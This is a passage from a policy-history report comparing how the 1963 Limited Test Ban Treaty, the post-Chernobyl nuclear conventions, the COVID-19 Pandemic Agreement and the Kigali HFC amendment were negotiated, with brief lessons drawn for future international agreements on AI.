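The Western draft of August 1962 became the working text in Moscow. On 12 July 1963, when the Americans and British met in London to prepare, Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, questioned its articles on withdrawal and on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Harriman reported in *Telegram 233 from London, July 12* that he insisted on presenting the text the allies had already agreed, and that Hailsham dropped his questions. The Russians soon objected to the same two articles.

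Khrushchev opened the talks on 15 July by handing over a short Soviet draft. Harriman gave him copies of the August draft in return. That afternoon Khrushchev agreed to remove a reference to France, which the Soviet draft had treated as a party even though France was not at the talks.

The next day Gromyko, by now foreign minister, went through the Western text. Harriman recorded in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko accepted the ban on underground explosions whose debris crossed a border, the ban on helping other countries to test, and the clauses on amendment and ratification. A drafting committee met on 17 July and settled the main article that morning with one disagreement, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. Harriman and Fisher then reported on progress in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, going through the August draft's preamble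 and six articles. These reports are all American, but they agree on which text the negotiators were editing.

| Subject | Western draft, August 1962 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Banned | Banned, along with any other nuclear explosion there |
| Underground explosions whose debris crosses a border | Banned | Banned, with a Soviet-inspired note that the clause does not prejudge a full ban |
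| Helping other countries to test | Banned | Banned |
| Explosions for peaceful purposes | Allowed if the three original parties agreed, or under a second, more complicated formula | No exception |
| Withdrawal | Three listed grounds, a request for a conference and a waiting period | A party decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and gives three months' notice |
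| Amendments | Consent of the three original parties and two-thirds of the others | A majority of all parties, including the original three |
| Entry into force | After ratification | After ratification |

The final treaty omitted only one of the August draft's six articles, the one on peaceful explosions. The other five correspond to the treaty's five articles, though the one on withdrawal changed a great deal.

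American engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and Harriman warned that giving up this option could lose the treaty votes in the Senate. Gromyko replied that an exception would make the treaty look weaker to the public. The Americans had already decided to trade the article allowing peaceful explosions for a withdrawal clause, which mattered more to them. Dropping the article widened the ban. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a guide published by Atomic Archive, quotes George Ball, the acting secretary of state, telling Kennedy that without extra controls it was hard to distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapon test.

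The withdrawal clause took up most of the remaining time. Gromyko at first opposed having one because it would make the parties look half-hearted. Hailsham agreed that it was awkward to discuss withdrawal while making a treaty, but he pointed out that Moscow had already reserved the right to reconsider if France kept testing. Harriman wanted wording that named no country but was broad enough to let the United States leave if China tested a bomb.

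By 19 July the Soviet side had moved from no withdrawal clause to a very loose one. In his guidance to the delegation (*Telegram From the Department of State*), Secretary of State Rusk objected that it would let a party cancel the treaty "for any reason whatever" at 90 days' notice, and predicted that the Senate would reject it. The Americans wanted withdrawal to depend on a nuclear explosion. On 20 July Gromyko offered a compromise that tied withdrawal to events "related to the contents of the treaty" (State Department, *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*). The final text, printed on 25 July in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, refers to "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this treaty". Later drafters used nearly the same words in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

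A larger threat to the treaty was Khrushchev's desire for a separate non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Harriman and Fisher feared that Gromyko would hold up the test ban until he got one. The Americans refused to link the two, and the Soviet side settled for a promise of further discussion. The negotiators initialled the test ban on 25 July, and ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*.

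### What the treaty left out

Underground testing continued for almost three decades. Kennedy helped win over the Senate and the military chiefs by promising a vigorous underground programme, and the United States went on to conduct several hundred more tests. The treaty therefore did little to slow the design of new weapons, which was one of Kuznetsov's original complaints.

The preamble to the 1963 treaty committed the parties to keep negotiating toward a full ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Hailsham had suggested a similar limit in London in July 1963, set at the size above which explosions would be easy to identify, but Harriman was sceptical. The UN opened a comprehensive treaty for signature in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

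The treaty permanently ended atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. This was a large gain for public health, which had been one of Dean's three arguments for a partial ban in 1962. He also argued that the ban would keep more countries from getting the bomb, since every existing nuclear power had held its first test above ground. That argument held only if those countries signed the treaty and could not start by testing underground.

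### China stays outside

The Americans had China most in mind. Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* that he and Macmillan had agreed in London that Harriman should raise the subject with Khrushchev alone because it was so sensitive. Harriman asked about China anyway at the opening session in Moscow. Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Gromyko would not give any assurance about China either.

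Neither man could have secured China's agreement. In 1957 the Soviet Union had promised to help China build a bomb, but it broke off that help two years later. Soviet and Chinese officials met in Moscow in July 1963 to discuss their quarrel, and the talks failed. On 31 July the Chinese government denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the monopoly of three nuclear powers, and it called for the complete destruction of all nuclear weapons. China had no reason to accept a limit that would have kept it from becoming a nuclear power, and nobody had offered it anything in return.

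China refused to sign the treaty, tested its first bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964, and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. France also refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. India signed, but its first test, in 1974, did not break the treaty because it was underground. Some of the officials who met in Washington on 13 June 1963 had expected the partial ban to have no real effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, and they were right in these cases.

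The treaty still survived. The Americans had fought for the right to withdraw if China tested, but they stayed in when it did. A handful of Chinese bombs could not overturn the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had thousands, so both could safely keep their promise even though China had made none. A limit that leaves out a rising power can last when that power is too weak to upset the balance between the parties. It would be much less stable if the outsider could catch up with the parties, or pass them, by doing what they had given up.

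### Crisis, leaders and draft

theoptionspace, a newsletter on AI governance, describes the hotline and the test ban as the first responses to the missile crisis. For the hotline this is convincing, because the crisis had shown how slowly the leaders' messages travelled. For the test ban the connection is looser. The dispute over inspections outlasted the crisis, and both governments had other reasons to stop testing in the air by the summer of 1963. Each had just completed a large series of tests, and Khrushchev told Harriman that it was hardly necessary to continue them. Washington expected another Soviet series soon and would not be ready for one of its own until the summer of 1964. Khrushchev may also have wanted to isolate China. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to take risks for an agreement, but it cannot explain why they reached this one in July rather than January.

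The timing fits the leaders' own decisions better. Kennedy announced the talks before most of his government knew about them, and Khrushchev changed his position on underground tests in a single speech. On 26 July, Khrushchev told Harriman that Kennedy's address of 10 June was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their meeting. Praise given just after he had secured the treaty is weak evidence, but it suggests that he took the speech as a genuine offer. Public pressure helped too. At the end of May, 34 senators had proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban, about half the number needed to approve a treaty.

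The 1962 Western draft helps explain why the negotiators needed only ten days once Khrushchev was willing to accept a test ban, though it did not make him willing. They could have started from another text, since the Soviet side had also brought a draft, and Gromyko said that wording would be easy once they agreed on substance. The advantage of the Western draft was that Washington had already cleared it. Harriman told Gromyko that officials there had studied its articles for months and that each phrase had a definite purpose. He could therefore settle much of it on the spot, but when Gromyko proposed new language on withdrawal, he had to consult Washington before answering. The draft also contained an article that the Americans were prepared to trade away.

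Without the August text, the talks might have taken several weeks longer. That delay would probably not have prevented the treaty, but a much longer one could have. Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November 1963, six weeks after the test ban took effect, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, two days before China's first nuclear test.

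## Chernobyl and COVID-19: how disasters open and close windows

A policy window can close when leaders change, as they did in Moscow in October 1964. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station and the COVID-19 pandemic illustrate other ways. Governments adopted two binding treaties five months after Chernobyl. COVID-19 killed far more people, yet governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic treaty, and by then the United States had left the talks.

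### Why windows close

Kingdon listed several ways a window can close. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if they have taken only a small step. They may try something larger, fail, and decide not to put more effort into it. The event may drop out of the news, or the people in important posts may change. Sometimes nobody offers a workable proposal in time. Drafting proposals in advance can solve only this last problem.

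In a 1972 article about American concern for the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described how the public loses interest in a problem. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts worry about a problem that most people ignore until some event alarms the public and makes it enthusiastic about a quick solution. Enthusiasm fades as people learn how much money a solution would take and that it would change arrangements that benefit many of them. Some become discouraged or bored, and attention moves to another issue. Downs added that organisations created during the burst of interest usually outlive it. With a limit on AI, discouragement would come when governments counted the investment and military advantages they were giving up.

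The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come, and which officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. He measured their effects by tracking newspaper coverage and congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Big events usually drew more attention, but the results depended on who was organised to use that attention. Seismologists and engineers brought Congress proposals for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and more of the discussion was about relief. Congress passed an oil spill law within 17 months of the tanker Exxon Valdez running aground in March 1989, after failing for more than a decade to agree on one.

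Birkland also noticed that people who benefit from existing policy try to contain an event's effects by treating it as a special case. The American nuclear industry did this after Chernobyl by pointing to the Soviet reactor's unusual design. Birkland measured attention in only one country's legislature, so his results are weak evidence about treaties. Wilkinson and colleagues, who cite him, apply the idea internationally and add that a new crisis can displace the old one.

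### Five months in 1986

Chernobyl's operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the station until its diesel generators started. They had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off some important safety systems, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A power surge destroyed the reactor, and winds carried radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union took 68 hours to disclose the explosion, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. By then, a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

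The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became the place where governments negotiated their response:

| Date in 1986 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April | The reactor explodes |
| 28 April | Sweden detects fallout, and Moscow announces the accident that evening |
| Early May | Australia proposes agreements on warning other countries and on emergency aid |
| 14 May | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, calls for an international system of nuclear safety |
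| 21 May | The IAEA's board calls a meeting of government experts |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 countries draft two treaties in Vienna |
| 25 August | Soviet scientists begin presenting their account of the accident, also in Vienna |
| 26 September | The IAEA's General Conference adopts both treaties and opens them for signature |
| 27 October | The treaty on early notification takes effect |

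The expert meeting took less than four of the 22 weeks between the explosion and adoption. Governments spent most of the remaining time waiting for meetings to begin.

Governments had good reasons to agree. The delay had embarrassed the Soviet Union, and Western criticism softened once Moscow promised a full account. Countries with reactors also worried about losing public support for nuclear power. At the experts' final session, Italy's representative said that governments had to make nuclear energy more acceptable to the public, and that Italy would find it hard to develop more nuclear power without public support. The summary record is in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).

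The treaties also place few demands on their parties. The notification treaty requires a country that has a serious nuclear accident to immediately warn the IAEA and any country that the release may affect, then supply details such as the cause, the size of the release and the weather forecast. Each party must keep a contact point open at all times. Under the assistance treaty, a country may ask others for help, and they must promptly say whether they can give it, but they need not give any. The notification treaty is in effect a legally binding incident channel rather than a limit on nuclear activity. Several delegations were pleased that neither treaty would require a bigger IAEA budget.

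The rules on entry into force were also unusually light. Only three countries had to consent, and they could do so by signature alone. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three did so on the day the treaty opened for signature, so it took effect a month later. Argentina's expert worried that so few countries could bring the treaty into force. By 1991, more than 70 of the IAEA's 112 members had adopted the two conventions.

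### Three Mile Island and the earlier guidelines

The work behind these texts had started after a smaller accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Excluding inert gases such as xenon, it released about 15 curies of radioactivity, compared with about 50 million at Chernobyl, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991). The United States tightened its own regulation, and the IAEA began offering voluntary safety reviews of power plants. Other governments felt little need for a treaty because hardly any harm had crossed a border.

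But some officials had begun to think about accidents that did cross borders. Austria raised the subject at the IAEA's conference in 1979, and the United States made a proposal in 1981. The agency set up two expert groups in 1982. One wrote INFCIRC/310, guidelines on emergency assistance that the agency published in 1984. The other wrote INFCIRC/321, which covered which events countries should report and how they should plan and exchange information. Neither document was binding. The IAEA recommended the assistance guidelines to countries negotiating agreements with their neighbours, and suggested that two countries could also adopt them during an emergency.

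The experts of July 1986 worked from these guidelines and from a working draft of each agreement prepared by IAEA staff. The IAEA later published the drafts together with both sets of guidelines. Australia's expert called the staff drafts invaluable, while Chile's thought the final texts were more comprehensive. Austria's expert nevertheless described the result as the guidelines transformed into draft conventions.

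The link is clearest for the assistance treaty, whose preamble mentions the IAEA's work on guidelines. It is looser for the notification treaty. Argentina's expert complained that the notification treaty left out recommendations from INFCIRC/321, and he wanted technical committees to keep working on that document's chapters on reportable events and integrated planning. Iran proposed mentioning advance planning for emergencies, but the American expert opposed it.

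Governments therefore had most of the ideas in writing for more than a year but did not act on them. The American expert acknowledged in August 1986 that countries had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the previous few months. Chernobyl made them willing, and the earlier work let them finish quickly. Starting from nothing, 62 delegations could hardly have completed two treaties in a month. They might have managed it in a year, though, and the Soviet Union and its neighbours would probably still have wanted an agreement by then.

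### Weapons and the duty to warn

The experts argued longest about nuclear weapons. Most delegations wanted the duty to warn to cover every nuclear accident, including one involving a bomb. Australia's expert said that two of the five nuclear-weapon states had resisted this at the start. One was the United States, whose expert said that until the day before, his instructions had been to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. To resolve this, the chairman proposed a new article under which countries "may" report accidents that the treaty does not otherwise cover. The United States accepted it, and its expert told the meeting that blocking a treaty the public urgently wanted would have been irresponsible.

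After Chernobyl, the United States shifted its position, but only as far as a voluntary clause on reporting weapons accidents. India's expert protested that some countries would get away with what they wanted while the rest had to conform. China had argued for full coverage, and its expert said he would recommend that Beijing promise to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

The duty to warn is also vague. It applies when a release has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another country, a phrase the treaty does not define. The country where the accident happens judges this first. Switzerland proposed a clearer rule, under which a country would have to warn others whenever it took measures to protect its own population from radiation. The Netherlands wanted similar wording, but settled for what its expert called an implicit understanding. Italy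 would not join the consensus on this point. GAO later found that some governments feared the wording would allow the same kind of delay as in 1986. Any agreement to report AI incidents would have the same problem, because the government with the most to hide would usually know first.

### Eight years to a safety convention

Neither treaty covers how to design or run a reactor safely. By 1986 the IAEA had published 60 codes and guides on the subject, all of them voluntary. When it surveyed 62 countries with nuclear plants or plans for them in 1983, only nine of those that replied had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement, and three of the nine had no plants in operation.

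After Chernobyl, an IAEA expert group proposed turning some of the standards into binding minimum rules, and the agency's director general thought this might be feasible. Many governments, including the US government, objected that mandatory standards with inspections would infringe national sovereignty and be expensive and impractical. The US government also thought that countries negotiating a common standard would settle on the lowest one.

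Governments expanded the voluntary measures instead. Teams of foreign specialists visited more plants, but only at the host country's invitation, and the host chose which reactor they saw. By 1991 they had reviewed 61 of the world's 412 operating power reactors, and only 13 of those they reviewed were built to Soviet designs. This fits Kingdon's point that a small step can satisfy the demand for a larger one. The American expert had said in August 1986 that the notification treaty was fully adequate and needed no additional arrangements to implement it.

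Interest in binding rules revived when communist governments fell in Eastern Europe and outsiders learned more about the older Soviet-designed reactors, some of which lacked emergency cooling or a structure to contain a release. In 1991 an IAEA conference recommended that the agency outline a safety convention. GAO urged the State Department, which still opposed mandatory standards, to reconsider. Of 24 governments that gave their views during the drafting, 21 wanted general principles without international enforcement. The other three, which had no civil reactors but had neighbours that did, wanted binding technical standards.

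A diplomatic conference adopted the safety convention on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after the explosion. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) required 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries that had started up a reactor, and took effect in October 1996. It is legally binding, but it commits countries to general principles and to reviewing each other's reports, with no inspectors to enforce it.

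### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. Ten days later the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told its board that the emergency response framework reflected conditions in the 1980s and needed reassessment, according to Diplomatic Courier. IAEA members approved an action plan in September, but it was voluntary.

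Switzerland then proposed the text of an amendment to the safety convention, requiring countries to design new plants to prevent long-term contamination and to apply the same aim to old ones. The United States and others opposed changing the treaty. In February 2015 the parties adopted the aim in a non-binding declaration instead.

Fukushima did not lead to a new treaty, even though the accident was severe, an experienced institution was in place and a proposal had been written. Most of the fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific, so fewer governments felt threatened than after Chernobyl. Governments also already had treaties on notification, assistance and safety, which can make a later disaster look like a reason to implement existing treaties better instead of negotiating a new one.

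### COVID-19 and the dispute over its origin

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a month after China reported the first cases in Wuhan. Chatham House, the London institute that published Wilkinson and colleagues' paper, puts the official death toll at more than 7 million and cites estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths. If the size of a shock alone determined whether it produced cooperation, COVID-19 should have produced it.

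Washington and Beijing instead blamed each other. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". Trump accused the WHO of favouring China, suspended American funding and in July gave notice that the United States would leave. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021.

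Investigators never settled where the virus came from. A joint team of Chinese and international scientists reported in March 2021 that a laboratory leak was extremely unlikely. The WHO's director general said the possibility needed more study, and 14 governments criticised the team's limited access to data. In July China rejected a second phase of the investigation that would have included laboratory audits. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but that the group could not rule out a leak without information China had not supplied.

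This dispute made a treaty harder to negotiate because a duty to share data or admit investigators looked like an accusation against one country. The Soviet Union also concealed the Chernobyl accident at first, but other countries could trace the fallout to it. Once it admitted the accident, it could support a duty to warn others without conceding anything more.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In March 2021 the leaders of about two dozen countries called for a pandemic treaty. Neither Joe Biden nor Xi Jinping signed the appeal. WHO members agreed to start negotiations in December 2021, 22 months after the emergency declaration, and gave themselves until May 2024 to finish. The WHO ended the emergency a year before that deadline, which the negotiators then missed.

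WHO members had more success with an existing treaty. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which already obliged countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The amendments created a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency. They took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. Chatham House's conclusion that COVID-19 produced "little or no durable international architecture" is therefore somewhat too harsh.

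When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop taking part in the treaty talks. The other members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and the American withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

The agreement is still not in force. WHO members left the most contested subject, the exchange of pathogens for medicines, to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of these benefits before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries worry about the burden on companies. WHO members set a deadline of May 2026 for the annex and were still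 negotiating it early that year. No country can sign the agreement until WHO members adopt the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect.

Chatham House adds that the agreement's provisions on fair access to vaccines and on long-term funding are missing or non-binding. Governments had found these subjects difficult long before COVID-19, and they already had a model for the annex. After Indonesia refused to share bird flu samples, WHO members adopted a framework in 2011 for sharing influenza viruses in return for vaccines. A lack of text therefore does not explain the delay. Extending the bargain to every dangerous pathogen put far more money at stake, and by the time governments discussed it in detail, vaccines had made the problem less frightening.

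### Chatham House's four conditions

Chatham House argues that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at the same time. All the major economies suffered similar harm, so they had similar reasons to cooperate. Institutions such as central banks and the G20, a forum of large economies, already existed. Officials agreed on the facts about how the crisis was spreading. Authority was concentrated enough for a few people to decide quickly. (The House of Representatives' first vote against the bailout suggests that this last condition held only partly.)

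Chatham House judges that COVID-19 failed to meet the conditions. It does not score Chernobyl against all four, but the two cases make a useful test:

| Condition | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric harm | No: the Soviet Union suffered most, much of Europe some, the United States very little | Closer: every major power lost lives and income, though at different times |
| Existing institutions | Yes: the IAEA, which could advise on safety but not regulate it | Yes: the WHO, which administered binding rules but could not enforce them |
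| Agreed facts | On the source of the fallout and the Soviet delay | No agreement on the origin |
| Concentrated authority | No: experts from 62 countries worked by consensus | Strong inside many countries, weak between them |

Symmetric harm explains these two cases poorly. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union permanently resettled more than 116,000 people, and West Germany paid its farmers over $100 million for contaminated crops. The United States suffered almost no damage but still joined the agreements that followed. COVID-19 spread its harm more evenly, yet it divided the two most powerful governments. Chatham House could reply that feeling equally vulnerable matters more than suffering equal harm. That is more plausible, but much harder to judge before governments have acted.

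The IAEA was ready to host negotiations after Chernobyl, as the WHO was during COVID-19. Chatham House says the WHO was already weak and had no means of enforcement, but the IAEA had no regulatory power over reactor safety either, and in 1991 it spent only about 6% of its regular budget on nuclear safety and radiation protection. The difference was that the Soviet Union used the IAEA to repair its reputation, while the United States tried to leave the WHO.

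The condition about agreed facts fits both outcomes best. But the experts in Vienna finished their drafts ten days before Soviet scientists began explaining in detail why the reactor had exploded. The experts only needed to agree on where the radiation came from and that the warning had come too late. A treaty on reactor design would have required agreement on much more. After an AI disaster, governments might agree on a duty to warn each other long before they agreed on what had gone wrong inside the system.

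Concentrated authority does not distinguish the response to Chernobyl from the response to COVID-19 well. Many governments took emergency powers during the pandemic, but those powers helped them close borders and buy vaccines for their own citizens. In 1986, any large delegation could have blocked the consensus, and the American government chose to change its expert's instructions.

These cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. Chatham House judges that the 2008 crisis met all four, so it cannot show whether three would have been enough. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their cases partly because the responses differed, and do not claim to be comprehensive. Their third case, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain but few international rules. The paper's closing list of favourable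 features also differs from the original four, replacing concentrated authority with a field in which experts already have recognised standing. Changing the list makes it easier to fit the conditions to a known outcome.

A pattern can easily appear by chance when only two crises are compared. Suppose that each of four conditions independently had an even chance of being present in any crisis and had no effect on the result. A given condition would be present in one success and absent in one failure a quarter of the time. The chance that this would happen for at least one of the four is 1 − (3/4)<sup>4</sup>, or about 68%. A better test would include many more disasters and choose them without regard to what followed, because people who study crises tend to remember the ones that produced a treaty or a conspicuous failure.

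## Two earlier US-China agreements: HFC gases and commercial hacking

The United States and China have twice agreed to restrain themselves without a disaster like Chernobyl to prompt them. In June 2013 they agreed to work together on limiting HFCs, gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners but warm the climate, and in October 2016 a binding treaty amendment set the limits. In September 2015 their presidents promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own industry. This was only a political commitment, which Beijing made after a few weeks of intense American pressure. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

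### Four years of drafts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced the worst of them first with HCFCs, which do less damage, and then with HFCs, which do none. But the switch to HFCs was adding to climate change, because a tonne of HFC-134a, the usual refrigerant in cars, warms the climate as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, filed the first proposal to control HFCs under the Montreal Protocol on 30 April 2009, according to IGSD's *Proposal by Island Nations aims to solve 1/3 of climate change problem* (2009). The United States, Canada and Mexico followed in September with a complete amendment, which the UN Environment Programme circulated in *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009). Most of the dates and percentages were in square brackets to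 show that they were open to negotiation. The three countries submitted a version every year.

More than 110 other countries came to support the proposal, but China, India and Brazil did not. IISD (2012) reported that delegates could not agree in July 2012 to set up a group to discuss it, because those three and others said that HFCs fell outside the scope of an ozone treaty. China's consent mattered most because it made more HFCs than any other country and, in one projection cited by CEEW, an Indian research institute, would account for 31% of the world's HFC emissions in 2050.

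### Why China changed its position

*China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart 2013) blamed China's resistance mainly on its state-owned chemical companies. They had invested heavily in HFC plants, which they could not convert to make the replacements. One of them, Sinochem Lantian, increased its profits from HFC-134a and similar products by 48% between 2010 and 2011.

The Chinese government was also divided. The environment ministry led China's delegation to the Montreal talks but was too weak to overrule the industry. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a powerful economic planning agency, regulated greenhouse gases at home but did not want to bargain in a forum that another ministry led.

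By 2013 the United States, Japan and Europe were discussing restrictions on HFCs. Chinese air conditioner makers would have to meet any such rules to export there, so they had reason to prefer a single international schedule. China's cabinet had also told the NDRC to control HFC emissions, and the agency had begun warning chemical companies that it would not tolerate a refusal to discuss a phase-down. Hart learned of those warnings from Chinese industry experts and wrote only days after the policy changed, but her account explains why the industry lost its veto when it did.

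At their summit at the Sunnylands estate in California on 7 and 8 June 2013, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to use "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol" to phase down HFCs, while continuing to report emissions under the UN climate convention (The White House, *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down*, 2013). The reference to the climate convention brought in the NDRC, which represented China under that convention. Obama's national security adviser said officials had done most of the work before the summit (Holland and Eckert, *U.S., China Agree To Reduce Use of Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2013).

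The Sunnylands statement set no dates or quantities, and it did not endorse the North American draft. In September the two presidents agreed to create the discussion group that delegates had failed to set up the year before. Its subjects would include finance, technology and an amendment.

Hart thought in June 2013 that the amendment was "ready to go today", but negotiators needed another 40 months. They had to agree on baselines (the past level of use from which each country would cut) and on the year in which developing countries would stop increasing their use. India, the European Union and a group of island states had proposed rival drafts. At a meeting in Vienna in July 2016, China and Pakistan wanted this freeze to start in 2025 or 2026, according to UNEP's *Party proposals regarding baselines, freeze dates and first reduction steps*. The European Union, most other rich countries and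 many African and Latin American ones wanted 2021, while India wanted 2031, so by then China's position was closer to the middle than India's.

The final talks took place in Kigali, Rwanda, where a Chinese official co-chaired the main negotiating group. After an all-night session, all 197 parties agreed on the morning of 15 October 2016.

### What changed between the drafts and the treaty

The limits changed a great deal between the first North American draft, the 2015 version in EPA's *Summary* (2016), from the American environmental regulator, and the adopted text, which Britain published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024):

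| Term | 2009 draft | 2015 draft | Kigali Amendment, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US baseline | Average use of HFCs and HCFCs, 2004–2006 | Average use of HFCs plus 75% of HCFCs, 2011–2013 | Average use of HFCs, 2011–2013, plus 15% of an earlier HCFC baseline |
| US limits, as a share of the baseline | 90% in 2013, 80% in 2017, 70% in 2020, 50% in 2025, 30% in 2029, 15% in 2033 | 90% in 2019, 65% in 2024, 30% in 2030, 15% in 2036 | 90% in 2019, 60% in 2024, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034, 15% in 2036 |
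| China's baseline | Same as the United States | Average use of HFCs plus 50% of HCFCs, 2011–2013 | Average use of HFCs, 2020–2022, plus 65% of an earlier HCFC baseline |
| China's limits, as a share of the baseline | 90% in 2016, 80% in 2020, 70% in 2023, 50% in 2031, 30% in 2035, 15% in 2043 | 100% in 2021, 80% in 2026, 40% in 2032, 15% in 2046 | 100% in 2024, 90% in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 20% in 2045 |
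| Ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the agreement | Within a year of the clause taking effect | Controls on such trade | From 2033 |

China gained most from the changes to its own schedule. Its first cut was to come three years after that of the United States under the first draft, but the Kigali Amendment sets it in 2029, ten years after the first US cut. By then the United States must be down to 30% of its baseline.

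The later baseline was also valuable to China. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the treaty's tenth anniversary, reports that HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year in 2016. If a country's use grew by 10% a year, its 2020–2022 average would be about 2.4 times its 2011–2013 average (1.1<sup>9</sup> ≈ 2.36), so a freeze based on the later years would allow more than twice as much HFC use.

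Extra time also made it easier for China to switch to substitutes. In 2013 the main producers of substitutes were DuPont and Honeywell, both American, and the Japanese company Daikin. A fast phase-down would have shifted much of the Chinese companies' business to these three, but the slower schedule gave the Chinese companies years to develop their own substitutes. The first draft would also have controlled two of the newest substitutes, which the final text leaves out.

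Rich countries also offered money through the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Chinese officials had recent evidence that the fund would pay, because in April 2013, two months before Sunnylands, it had agreed to give China up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs by 2030.

The trade ban probably did less to change China's position. A stricter version had been in the draft since 2009, and China had rejected that draft. The ban does give China, a large exporter, a reason to stay in the agreement, since Chinese companies would otherwise lose the right to sell HFCs to its members from 2033. National rules in China's export markets were a more immediate threat in 2013.

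Much of the remaining legal text survived almost word for word. The Kigali Amendment keeps the first draft's licensing system for imports and exports, and still requires 20 ratifications for the amendment to take effect and 70 for the trade ban. This structure survived partly because the drafters had taken it largely from the protocol's earlier amendments. The rule on HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas produced as a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, became looser. The 2009 draft capped emissions at a proposed 0.1% of a factory's output of HCFCs, while the final text requires countries to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable".

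### Ratification and compliance

China formally accepted the amendment on 17 June 2021. The US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, and the United States ratified it on 31 October, 16 months after China. Senators also asked the administration to seek an end to China's status as a developing country under the protocol. Both governments joined more than two years after other countries' ratifications had brought the amendment into force on 1 January 2019.

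In December 2020, before the treaty vote, Congress passed a law directing the EPA to phase down HFCs on nearly the same schedule as the treaty. American manufacturers that sold the replacements supported the law because they expected to profit from the limit, which made it much easier to approve.

By July 2026, 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified. UNEP reports that all but one of the developed countries had met their first targets, and that almost all the developing countries in China's group had met the 2024 freeze. Production and use across all developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, which UNEP calls a significant achievement. But 2022 was also the last year that counted toward the baseline for China's group, and some companies may have raised output until then to secure a higher limit. This makes the later fall weaker evidence of restraint.

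Governments report their own production, imports and exports, and a committee reviews the figures. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of CFC-11, a chemical the protocol had already banned, and in 2019 they traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Outsiders could detect the violation without entering the country, as they can with nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

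### The sanctions threat of 2015

Obama had also intended to use the Sunnylands summit to confront Xi about hacking. Four months earlier, an American security company had publicly traced years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army. But just before the summit, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, concludes that the leaks weakened Washington's position.

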